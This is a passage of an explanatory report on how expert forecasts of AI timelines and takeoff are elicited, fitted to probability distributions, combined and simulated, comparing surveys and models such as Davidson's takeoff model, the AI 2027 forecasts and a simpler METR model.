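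Invitations for the fourth round went to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. The analysis used 1,580 of the 2,052 responses. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old at publication, a long delay for a forecast of a date 18 years ahead.

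Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked for the years by which each of five levels of automation would have a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of being reached. For a single broadly capable system that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid for, the combined forecast was 28, 56 and 99 years, respectively.

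The survey had no upper limit on answers, and fifteen of the 164 respondents gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away. Gruetzemacher and colleagues took these answers to mean "never", which some of the fifteen confirmed in comments, and left them out of the numerical analysis of those questions. The fifteen were about 9% of the sample, so leaving out their answers hardly affects the median but removes much of the late tail.

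In the same survey, after allowing for role, region and gender, attendees of a conference on human-level AI gave even-odds dates for the 99% system that were less than half as far away as those from attendees of the two general conferences. The gap between their 10% and 90% dates was also less than half as wide, so the people most interested in the question were more confident as well as more optimistic. In the wider group, 41 of 157 experts gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% to at least one near-term event, such as the arrival of a particular level of self-driving car within three years.

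### Fitting gamma curves to the answers

Each respondent supplies three points, and the analyst needs a whole curve to compare or combine them. AI Impacts and Gruetzemacher's team both used the gamma distribution, whose density at x years is proportional to

x^(k−1) × e^(−x/θ)

where k sets the shape and θ stretches the curve along the time axis. A gamma curve starts at zero, leans to the right and has no maximum. Its tail eventually falls almost exactly like an exponential curve, so it is thin-tailed in the sense used here, despite having no upper bound.

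The fit uses least squares. For each of the three points, the computer subtracts the gamma curve's probability by that year from the respondent's probability and squares the difference. It then searches for the k and θ that minimize the sum of the three squares. With two adjustable numbers and three points, the curve usually can't pass through all of them.

A curve fitted to two of an expert's answers sometimes comes close to the third. Suppose one person gave the median answers from the 2023 survey, which were 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. A gamma curve with k of about 1.7 and θ of about 14.7 years passes through the 20-year and 50-year points and puts the 10% quantile at 5.5 years. A lognormal through the same two points puts it at 8 years, which is a worse match. The curves also differ on waits of more than 100 or 200 years, which the respondent wasn't describing. The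 gamma curve gives a 0.5% chance of a wait longer than 100 years, compared with 1.2% for the lognormal. For 200 years, the chances are about 1 in 120,000 and 1 in 1,600.

Adamczewski found a more serious fault in how the computer measured the fit. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Measured by squared differences, this error is no worse than moving a probability from 50% to 60%, but it cuts the respondent's 10% chance of a longer wait to about 0.02%. The fitting method tended to make this kind of error at the 10% or 90% point and never at the 50% point, so it distorted the tails. By his informal count, more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

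He preferred a logarithmic measure of error, which penalises such changes near 0% and 100% much more heavily. He also fitted flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. Neither alternative changed the combined forecast much, apparently because most of the original fits were acceptable. So the gamma family summarises a large group's views reasonably well over the range the survey asked about, but a modeller should check any one respondent's fitted curve against the raw answers before using it.

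### Forecasts that have come due

Almanac questions show that people's ranges are too narrow, but not whether AI forecasters tend to predict events too early or too late. Some short-term AI forecasts can now be checked, and most of the misses are in one direction.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments). In 2026 it concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Todd (2026), a panel member, scored his own forecasts alongside the group's in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, a higher figure than most. AI systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench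 Pro, a test of competitive programming, he had forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

Most panel members had expected AI systems to reach a time horizon of three hours, at an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026, but the systems reached it in April. Superforecasters had predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would be $90 billion by the end of the year, but it was $100 billion by July.

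The largest miss was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, an AI system appears to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take years. Todd himself had given only a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Even specialists had disagreed widely. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter gave AI an 81% chance of solving such a problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

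If the proof holds, the event came 21 months after the survey. An expert who said "at least two years" in December 2024 would have sounded cautious, but a PERT curve with that minimum would have given zero probability to what happened. These errors were at the early end of the range, whereas modellers who worry about tails mostly look at the maximum. Setting the minimum too late can also do more damage, because people have less time to prepare when an event comes earlier than forecast.

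Some of the pattern comes from timing. By 2026, events can prove a forecast of 2054 too late, but not too early. Similarly, because a best score never falls, a forecast of the best score by the end of 2026 can prove too low months before the deadline, but can't prove too high until then. The errors also aren't independent. Most of them occurred because the faster rate of progress that began in 2024 continued, so ten such misses are much weaker evidence of bias than ten unrelated ones.

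Forecasts for 2025 have all reached their deadlines, and their errors were more balanced. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. The respondents weren't typical of the field, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Todd judges that the leaders of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic, and that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress. He and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or GDP so far.

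The long-range survey forecasts have shifted in the same direction as the short-range errors. The even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If forecasters used all their evidence well, an outsider couldn't predict which way their next revision would go. Three earlier dates in a row suggest that the forecasts started too late, but this would happen by chance one time in eight if each revision were equally likely to go either way, and the people answering changed from one survey to the next.

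### Combining several experts

With several experts, a modeller can average their minimums, their most likely values and their maximums, and build one PERT curve from the three averages. Or the modeller can build a curve for each expert and average the probabilities, which gives a mixture. A simulation draws from a mixture by picking an expert at random each time and then drawing a value from that expert's curve. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, the survival probability is

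S(x) = w₁S₁(x) + w₂S₂(x) + …

Suppose Expert A gives 1, 4 and 13 years, and Expert B gives 3, 20 and 71. These average to 2, 12 and 42, the estimate used in the earlier examples. The table uses a PERT curve for each expert and weights the two curves equally.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Mixture | PERT from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0 years | 25.7 years | 15.3 years | 15.3 years |
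| Standard deviation | 2.1 years | 12.1 years | 13.5 years | 7.1 years |
| Median | 4.8 years | 24.3 years | 8.7 years | 14.6 years |
| Within 5 years | 54% | 0.8% | 27% | 4.8% |
| Between 10 and 20 years | 1.6% | 28% | 15% | 48% |
| Later than 30 years | 0 | 34% | 17% | 3.1% |
| Later than 42 years | 0 | 11% | 5.4% | 0 |

The two methods give exactly the same mean but differ in almost every other respect. Averaging the three numbers puts nearly half of the probability between 10 and 20 years, a period that A thinks very unlikely and to which B gives barely more than a quarter. It also removes almost all of the probability that A gives to an arrival within five years, and cuts the chance of a wait longer than 30 years from 17% to 3%. This method discards the experts' disagreement, which was the best evidence of how uncertain the date is.

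The mixture keeps each expert's tail at half its original probability. It is still bounded, ending at year 71, the later of the two maximums. Any overconfidence in the individual curves carries over to the mixture, and if A and B both overlook the same possibility, the mixture leaves it out too.

Averaging can fail in the opposite way when one person gives an extreme answer. In the 2023 survey, the median answer for when full automation of labour would have a 50% chance of happening was 70 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 784,000 years. In a mixture, one respondent in a thousand can change the probability of any date by at most 0.1 percentage points.

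AI Impacts has always combined its respondents' forecasts by averaging their probabilities, which preserves minority views. In its 2023 results, the combined curve for full automation of labour reached 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843. Few individuals hold a view like that. Adamczewski plotted the respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 and found one cluster near zero and another near one. The gap of several centuries between the 50% and 80% dates comes largely from a minority who think the milestone is very far off.

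A median over respondents treats such a minority differently, because it takes the middle one of everyone's probabilities for each year. If 60% of the respondents are nearly certain of arrival by some date and 40% think it almost impossible, the median is close to certainty, while the average is about 60%. In all the cases that Adamczewski examined, the median gave a more concentrated forecast than the average. He still used the median for his own headline curve, with very low confidence that it was an improvement. His curve, which also merges the questions about tasks and occupations, reaches 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103. He recommends publishing the range of opinion beside the median to show the disagreement it hides. For 2048, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

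He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which responds more strongly to extreme views. If two experts give 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric method gives 1.0%. This makes sense if the expert has real grounds for distinguishing 1% from 0.1%, but the experiments on ranges suggest that people often don't. With the geometric method, an answer of exactly 0% or 100% also overrides everybody else's, and many respondents' answers and fitted curves included those values.

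Project planners have faced the same problem with PERT itself. Neely (2017), in *Project Scheduling Disputes*, proposed a Bayesian method that uses each expert's three numbers to update a prior belief, and replaces the beta with unbounded distributions. It includes a calibration step that can allow for experts whose estimates tend to be off. The final output is a mean and a variance for use in a schedule. These can reflect a wide disagreement, but a modeller can't tell from them whether the experts form two camps, as A and B do. A timeline modeller would need to keep the whole curve, because the early and late forecasts would call for different plans.

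## Which distributions do published AI timeline and takeoff models use?

Published models turn expert ranges into several kinds of distribution. Davidson's takeoff model spreads the probability for most inputs evenly, on a logarithmic scale, on either side of a best guess. The forecast behind *AI 2027* mainly uses lognormals, and a simpler model from METR uses triangular distributions. A method for estimating the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks uses PERT, but it doesn't forecast dates. In the timeline models, the late tail often depends more on one dominant input or one assumption about the trend than on the shape of the input distributions.

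### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in his 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The model belongs to a long line of forecasts based on computing power, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces back to Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In her 2020 "biological anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like the human brain, and reached a median of 2050. Davidson used her distribution for the training requirement and added a feedback loop in which AI that can do some research work speeds up the research that produces better AI.

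For every other input, he chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. The best guess is the median, and no draw can fall outside the other two values. The distribution is log-uniform on each side of the best guess, so equal ratios within a side get equal probability. For example, the interval from 2 to 4 gets as much as the interval from 4 to 8.

For the estimate of 2, 12 and 42 years, Davidson's method gives a 13% chance of a wait longer than 30 years and an 8% chance of one longer than 34, compared with 3.1% and 0.7% for PERT. The means are similar, at 14.8 years for Davidson's method and 15.3 for PERT. The log-uniform curve has its highest density at the minimum of 2 years, falls until year 12, jumps up there and then falls again. That shape would be odd for an expert who thinks 12 years is the most likely wait, but the method suits one who thinks the wait is equally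 likely to be shorter or longer than 12 years.

The instructions in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the public code repository, conflict with Davidson's account. They define the three values as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of a distribution, which would put one draw in ten outside the range. Davidson's account explicitly rules out such draws and accompanies the published results, so it is the better guide to those results. Anyone who reruns the code should check which rule it follows.

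### Dependence and rejected draws

When sampling the inputs, Davidson assumed a strong correlation between the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment, because whatever makes spending on software research grow quickly would probably do the same for hardware. He also assumed medium correlations between the training requirement and both the growth of investment and the "effective FLOP gap" (the factor by which effective compute must grow between 20% and 100% automation). He thought he had probably set the correlations too high, which would make extreme outcomes too common, but noted that the hard limits on each input have the opposite effect.

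The simulation also discards draws which imply that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research and development, since this was false in 2023. It then redraws every input except the training requirement. Large gaps are often incompatible with low training requirements, so this step lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude in the distribution Davidson specified to 3.3 in the one the simulation uses.

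This helps explain why the median of the simulations differs from a single run on the best guesses. With every input at its best guess, takeoff lasts about five years. The smaller gap lowers the median to about four years, and the possibility that research is easier to automate than other work lowers it further, to about three.

### The training requirement and the late tail

The training requirement is the only input for which Davidson did not use three values, and it is the most important driver of takeoff speed in his analysis. He ran the simulation a second time using a distribution with a much lower median for this input. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents both analyses, the main one based on 10,000 samples. In the table, the requirement is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train fully capable AI with 2020 algorithms. The takeoff figures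 cover only simulations in which full automation arrives by 2100.

| Quantile | Full automation, median requirement 10^36 | Full automation, median requirement 10^31 | Takeoff, 10^36 | Takeoff, 10^31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 | 2027 | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 50% | 2043 | 2033 | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 2070 | 2044 | 7.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054 | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |
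| 99% | 2100 or later | 2100 or later | 28 years | 20 years |

Changing this distribution alone moves the 10% quantile by less than three years and the 90% quantile by at least 45 years. Much of the late tail comes from the training requirement, so a modeller could replace every log-uniform input with a PERT curve and still get a late tail.

In the main analysis, 89% of the simulations reach full automation before 2100. Based on the published quantiles, the hazard rate (the yearly chance of full automation in simulations that haven't yet reached it) averages about 3.4% between 2043 and 2070 and about 2% between 2070 and 2100. It falls over time, as it does for a heavy-tailed distribution, although nearly all the inputs are bounded. The simulations stop at 2100, so they can't show whether the rate keeps falling.

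*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different results, with medians of 2045 for full automation and 3.6 years for takeoff. The difference probably comes from different versions of the model or its inputs. Random variation is unlikely to explain it, because with 10,000 independent samples, a repeat run would typically move the median date by only about three months and the median takeoff by a few weeks. Davidson's report also gives two figures for the 90% quantile for takeoff, about 11 years in its summary of the calculation and 12.5 in its table of results.

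### Adjustments, objections and newer inputs

Davidson widened the simulated distribution by eye at both ends to reflect his own beliefs. His 10% quantile for takeoff was 0.3 years and his 90% quantile was 20 years, with the median still at about three. He widened the fast end to allow for a sudden jump in capabilities, which the model excludes because it assumes that AI improves smoothly with more research. He widened the slow end, raising the 90% quantile by more than seven years, to allow for delays in gathering data, deploying AI and moving researchers to new work.

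In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objects to how Davidson chose the range for the gap. Davidson had combined several lines of evidence into a best guess of 4 orders of magnitude, including about 5 from how language models improve with scale and about 2 from the relation between brain size and intelligence. The reviewer argues that much of this evidence sets only a lower bound. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 2 and another that it is at least 4, the two should be combined into "at least 4" rather than averaged. The reviewer also thinks the gap could exceed 8 orders of magnitude, the top of Davidson's plausible range, if the hardest tasks require both more training and a much more expensive kind of training.

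The objection matters for any three-point estimate, because averaging lower bounds makes the most likely value too small, and no choice of distribution can correct that. The reviewer also saw a good chance that takeoff would be faster and earlier than in the model, because a new algorithmic trick might suddenly complete the job. The reviewer therefore thought that the true value might lie outside Davidson's range, and that takeoff might happen in a way the structure of his model doesn't cover.

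By 2025 some of the best guesses were out of date. An update that year put the growth of effective compute at about twelvefold a year, up from about 2.5-fold in the original interactive model. It also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the work of AI research, an estimate based on little data. That assumption cut the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32. The new growth rates alone moved the central date from about 2040 to late 2034, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. When the update also allowed for slower growth in spending, the conservative scenario reached full automation in 2035 and the aggressive one in 2026. These dates are not quantiles, because each scenario combines inputs that all push the date in the same direction.

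### The lognormals behind *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* team started from ranges with stated probabilities. Their *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, works 30 times faster, and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. The models exclude wars, pandemics, major supply disruptions and deliberate slowdowns.

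For most inputs, each forecaster gave an 80% interval, and the simulation used the lognormal distribution with its 10% and 90% quantiles at the ends. If the ends are L and U, then

median = √(L × U)

σ = ln(U/L)/2.56

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Two numbers fix the whole curve, so the forecaster has no separate say over the median or the mode. If the expert who gave 2, 12 and 42 years meant the outer values as an 80% interval, the lognormal has a median of 9.2 years and a mode of 2.2. It ignores the 12 altogether. It also gives a 10% chance of a wait longer than 42 years and a 2% chance of one longer than 100.

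One of their two models, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without constant feedback. The forecasters measured each gap in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Six of the gaps have lognormal distributions, and the simulation calculates the seventh from assumptions about time horizons. The simulation draws the gaps with a positive correlation because the forecasters reasoned that if one capability is hard to achieve, the others probably will be too.

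Lifland's estimate for working without feedback shows how little evidence some of these curves are based on. He guessed that removing automatic scores would add 1 to 18 months, that this step covered 5% to 50% of the distance to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, and that progress on the earlier gaps would leave 10% to 50% of the work still to do. If the three guesses are independent lognormals, they combine to an 80% interval of 0.8 to 45 months, which is the interval he used. The resulting curve has a median of 6 months and a mean of 21, and gives a 1% chance that this gap alone takes more than 19 years at the 2024 rate. That 19-year figure follows from the three guesses and the choice of a lognormal, and no one judged it directly.

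### When the trend matters more than the curve

Their other model extends the trend in time horizons. In early 2025, AI systems could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 15 minutes. The forecasters estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need on an extrapolation of METR's tasks. Lifland's median was 10 working years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was six weeks. Both used a doubling time of about 4.5 months, with an interval from 2.5 to 9 months.

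Lifland's interval spans a factor of 14,400, but the number of doublings determines the date. Getting from 15 minutes to one month of work takes about 9 doublings, to 10 years about 16, and to 1,200 years about 23. Because the number of doublings depends on the logarithm of the horizon, a heavy-tailed lognormal distribution for the required horizon becomes a thin-tailed normal distribution for the number of doublings.

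The forecasters also had to decide whether each doubling would take as long as the last. In the April version, Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. The table shows how long the doublings take in each case, starting from 4.5 months, without the model's other adjustments, such as the speed-up from AI doing AI research.

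| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.5 years | 2.4 years | 5.4 years |
| 10 years | 6.1 years | 3.1 years | 14 years |
| 1,200 years | 8.7 years | 3.4 years | 30 years |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, all the doublings together take no more than ten times as long as the first. Starting from 4.5 months, AI would reach an infinite time horizon within 45 months. Raising the required time horizon from 10 years to 1,200 years adds only about four months. In 45% of Lifland's simulations, therefore, this requirement could hardly delay the forecast, even though it is the model's widest input and however heavy its tail. Fixing the rate of acceleration is a strong assumption. The forecasters argued that growth would accelerate because an AI system able to plan a month of work needs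 to learn little more to plan two. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the acceleration continues indefinitely.

The published results fit this arithmetic. Jurkovic required a horizon 80 times shorter than Lifland did, yet both had a median of 2027 in this model. Their 90th percentiles differed more, at 2039 for Lifland and 2033 for Jurkovic.

### The revisions of May and December 2025

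In May 2025 Lifland revised both models after receiving feedback. He replaced the fixed odds of accelerating growth with odds that start lower and rise as time horizons lengthen, and he treated the rate of acceleration as uncertain too. The largest change to the medians came from elsewhere in the model, where he better accounted for diminishing returns to software research. The table gives his forecasts before and after.

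| Lifland's forecast for a superhuman coder | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, April | October 2025 | August 2027 | 2039 |
| Time horizons, May | April 2026 | February 2029 | 2052 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April | December 2025 | December 2028 | after 2050 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May | February 2026 | March 2030 | 2095 |

In the time-horizon model, the revision moved the median by 18 months but the 90% quantile by 13 years, so comparing only the medians makes the change look modest.

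In December, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed an error in the code. The simulation was supposed to raise the speed of AI progress gradually as AI took over more research. If that speed was 1.1 times normal at the start and 8.5 times at the end, it should have been 1.87 times normal halfway through, but the code made it 3.06. The error shifted the median by about nine months, half as much as the entire May revision of the time-horizon model did. Comparing distribution families would not have revealed the error.

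They had never treated the simulations as their final forecasts. In April, Lifland's overall median was 2030, two or three years later than his models' medians, and Jurkovic's was 2028. The median from FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose three forecasters worked with them, was 2033. Lifland and FutureSearch both put the 90% quantile after 2050, and Jurkovic put it at 2040. The December notes also include a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

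### The AI Futures Model and a simpler rival

The AI Futures Model replaced these forecasts at the end of 2025. It has 33 parameters, according to Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's research note on a simpler alternative. He admired the detail but thought that so many parameters could make the model more sensitive to its assumptions and harder to understand. He particularly disliked its dependence on time horizons, which he considers too poorly defined to determine how fast the doublings accelerate.

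Kwa and the AI Futures forecasters also disagree about how far computing power can replace researchers. In Kwa's model, it can do so without limit. Lifland rejected that assumption because it implies that infinite computing power would produce infinitely fast progress, so the AI Futures Model makes the two inputs harder to substitute for each other. Kwa replied that the ratio of computing power to labour changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period that matters, too little for the difference to affect the results much. The AI Futures Model's plausible range for how easily one input can replace the other also includes Kwa's value. On that evidence, the choice makes little difference to a forecast for the early 2030s, although it could matter a good deal in a model of what happens after full automation.

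Two equations describe his model. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, C the supply of computing power, L the number of human researchers and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. Software improves at the rate

S′ = [L/(1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

and the automated share is

f = σ(v × [log(CS) − log E])

The first equation divides L by 1 − f to represent people concentrating on the tasks AI can't yet do. At 50% automation there are twice as many people for each remaining task, and at 99% a hundred times as many. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing power contribute, and a higher β makes further improvements harder to find. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads as AI improves. The automated share never reaches 100%, so Kwa forecasts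 the date of 99% automation.

His note lists eight assumptions. Three are single values or fixed paths. Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, and computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. The other five are ranges:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Share of research tasks automated in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
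| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty of further software progress, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Labour's share of the total contribution, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total contribution of labour and computing power, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |

Kwa gave the uncertain parameters independent triangular distributions. The note gives the ends of each range but not the peak. He also pointed out that some quantities in the equations do not have triangular distributions, because the simulation calculates them from the parameters it draws. For example, the exponents α and ζ both depend on the same two draws, so they are also not independent of each other.

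The median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in the note's summary and mid-2032 in its list of findings. This is close to Lifland's December 2025 median for full coding automation in the AI Futures Model, which was mid-2032. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, since Kwa based his model on that one, called his inputs "basically educated guesses" and spent about 15 hours on the project.

### Kwa's deadline of 2036

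Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless AI progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. He meant roughly that a wall occurs if growth in computing power and researchers slows in about 2030, no new architecture appears, and companies find nothing else worth spending more resources on.

Kwa supported the claim with a sensitivity analysis that varies one input while drawing the others at random. Davidson held the other inputs fixed in his equivalent test, and his reviewer had asked for something closer to Kwa's method. The median passes 2036 only if automation is slow, with 1/v above 3.6, and only about one draw in ten from a symmetric triangular distribution is that high. Raising β to 0.9 moves the median only to 2034. A late date therefore needs either very slow automation or fairly slow automation combined with difficult software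 progress.

Independent draws make that combination rare. But the two could well have a common cause, such as AI research depending on a kind of judgement that AI systems are slow to acquire. They should then be positively correlated, as in Davidson's model and *AI 2027*, which would make late dates more common. The fixed paths narrow the forecast further. Every simulation uses the same path for computing power, even though a collapse in investment is one of the most obvious ways for progress to stall.

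Kwa's conclusion is easier to defend for medians than for whole distributions. Lifland's December 2025 forecast had a median before 2036 but a 90th percentile of 2085. The two exceptions, a wall and a deliberate slowdown, are also the main reasons to expect a late date, so the conclusion doesn't settle how much probability to put on the years after 2036.

### PERT in a model of cyber risk

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, uses PERT to estimate harm over a one-year period. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks down into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. Experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each of these quantities.

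Murray and colleagues use beta distributions on the range 0 to 1 for success probabilities, and PERT distributions for quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers. For the PERT distributions, they treat the expert's outer values as quantiles rather than end points. They then search numerically for the end points that best match those quantiles, keeping the mode where the expert put it and the minimum above zero.

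The fit can fail when the expert's lower value is close to zero. If the 5% and 95% quantiles are 2 and 42 years and the mode is 12, no choice of end points matches both quantiles, because the curve can't start below zero. Modellers who use this method should compare the fitted quantiles with the expert's answers, especially the lower one.

In each run, the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. The output is a mixture in which each run reflects one expert's views. If an expert is pessimistic about both the number of attackers and their chance of success, the high values occur in the same runs. Picking a new expert for each factor would usually combine those high values with someone else's lower ones. In their trial of language models as simulated experts, Murray and colleagues instead took a plain average of the estimates from five profiles.

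Murray and colleagues chose the beta family partly because its bounds rule out impossible values, and partly to use one family throughout. They mention gamma and lognormal curves as alternatives for costs. They warn that the method probably underestimates total risk when losses have a fat tail, because their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about an average, not the spread of individual outcomes. An expert might be fairly sure that the average attack costs between $1 million and $3 million, even though a rare one costs $1 billion. They recommend modeling such extreme cases separately.

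### The same estimate under each method

The table applies the three timeline methods, and standard PERT for comparison, to the same estimate of 2, 12 and 42 years. This separates the effect of the distribution from everything else in the models. The lognormal uses 2 and 42 as the ends of an 80% interval, while the other methods use them as the minimum and maximum.

| Method | Within 5 years | Median | Later than 30 years | Later than 42 years |
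|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two log-uniform halves (Davidson) | 26% | 12 years | 13% | 0 |
| Lognormal (*AI 2027*) | 30% | 9.2 years | 16% | 10% |
| Triangular (Kwa) | 2% | 17.5 years | 12% | 0 |
| Standard PERT | 5% | 14.6 years | 3.1% | 0 |

The methods differ most in the probability they give to arrival within the next five years. Davidson's method and the lognormal give it at least five times the probability that PERT does, because they work on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 2 to 5 years is about three-quarters as large as the step from 12 to 42. A modeller who switches from PERT to a lognormal to get a longer late tail will also make the median more than five years earlier, unless the expert supplies the median separately.

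The models' actual outputs are harder to compare, because they forecast different events and exclude different kinds of delay.

| Model | Input distributions | Dependence between inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, Davidson | Log-uniform on each side of a best guess, with hard limits; separate distribution for the training requirement | Medium to strong correlations; simulation rejects draws that contradict the present | Full automation of cognitive tasks: 10% by 2029, median 2043, 90% in 2100 or later |
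| *AI 2027* time-horizon model, revised May 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic | Mostly lognormals from 80% intervals; separate odds for the type of trend | Odds of accelerating growth rise with the time horizon | Superhuman coder (Lifland): 10% by April 2026, median February 2029, 90% by 2052 |
| *AI 2027* benchmarks-and-gaps model, revised May 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic | Lognormals for six of seven gaps; simulated distribution for the other | Positive correlation between gaps | Superhuman coder (Lifland): 10% by February 2026, median March 2030, 90% by 2095 |
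| Simplified model, METR | Triangular, with fixed paths for researchers and computing power | Independent draws | 99% automation of AI research: median 2032 |
| Cyber-risk method, Murray and colleagues | Beta for probabilities; PERT with fitted end points for quantities | All factors in a run come from one expert | Harm over one year, not a date |

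## What does Monte Carlo simulation do to the tails of the inputs?

All of these models use Monte Carlo simulation to turn uncertain inputs into a distribution of outputs. The thickness of the output's late tail depends on the input tails, whether extreme inputs occur together, and how the model combines the inputs. Adding independent durations thins the tail, but dividing by an uncertain speed can produce a fat tail even when every input is bounded.

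### Drawing, running and counting

A Monte Carlo simulation draws one value for each input, runs the model on those values and records the output, such as the year of full automation. It repeats this many times and sorts the outputs. The share of outputs beyond a given year estimates the survival probability for that year, and the middle value estimates the median.

To draw a value, the computer picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and finds the quantile at that level. For a triangular distribution, a draw above the mode is

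x = c − √[(1 − u)(c − a)(c − b)]

With the estimate of 2, 12 and 42 years, u = 0.9 gives 42 − √120, or about 31 years.

Van Slyke, who proposed Monte Carlo simulation for project schedules, recommended 10,000 runs to estimate a project's expected length, according to Naldi and Flamini's *Project Makespan Estimation* (2017). With 200 tasks and triangular distributions, that took 20 minutes on an IBM 7090. By their figures, a good laptop is about two million times as fast, so computing time rarely limits a simple model today.

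### How many runs a tail needs

If an outcome has probability p, the share of n independent runs that produce it has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n]. For rare outcomes, the error relative to p matters more. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives this relative error as √[(1 − p)/p] for a single run, which grows without limit as p shrinks toward zero. Dividing by √n gives the relative error for n runs.

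| True probability | Standard error with 10,000 runs | Relative error | Runs needed for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 points | 1% | 100 |
| 10% | 0.3 points | 3% | 900 |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 10% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 points | 32% | 99,900 |

Estimating a 1% tail probability takes 99 times as many runs as estimating a 50% probability with the same relative precision. With too few runs, the estimated probability of a rare event is usually zero. The graphs in Kwa's METR note each show 40 runs, and two out of three such graphs would not include an outcome that has a 1% chance.

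Simulated quantiles have sampling errors too. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) shows how to measure them from the sorted outputs. With 10,000 runs, the estimated 99% quantile is the 9,901st value, and a 95% confidence interval runs roughly from the 9,880th value to the 9,920th. For the PERT curve of 2, 12 and 42 years, that interval is about 32.7 to 33.6 years. For the lognormal with a median of 10 years and a 90% quantile of 33.2, it is about 83 to 95 years. Extreme values lie farther apart in a heavy tail, so its quantiles are harder to estimate precisely.

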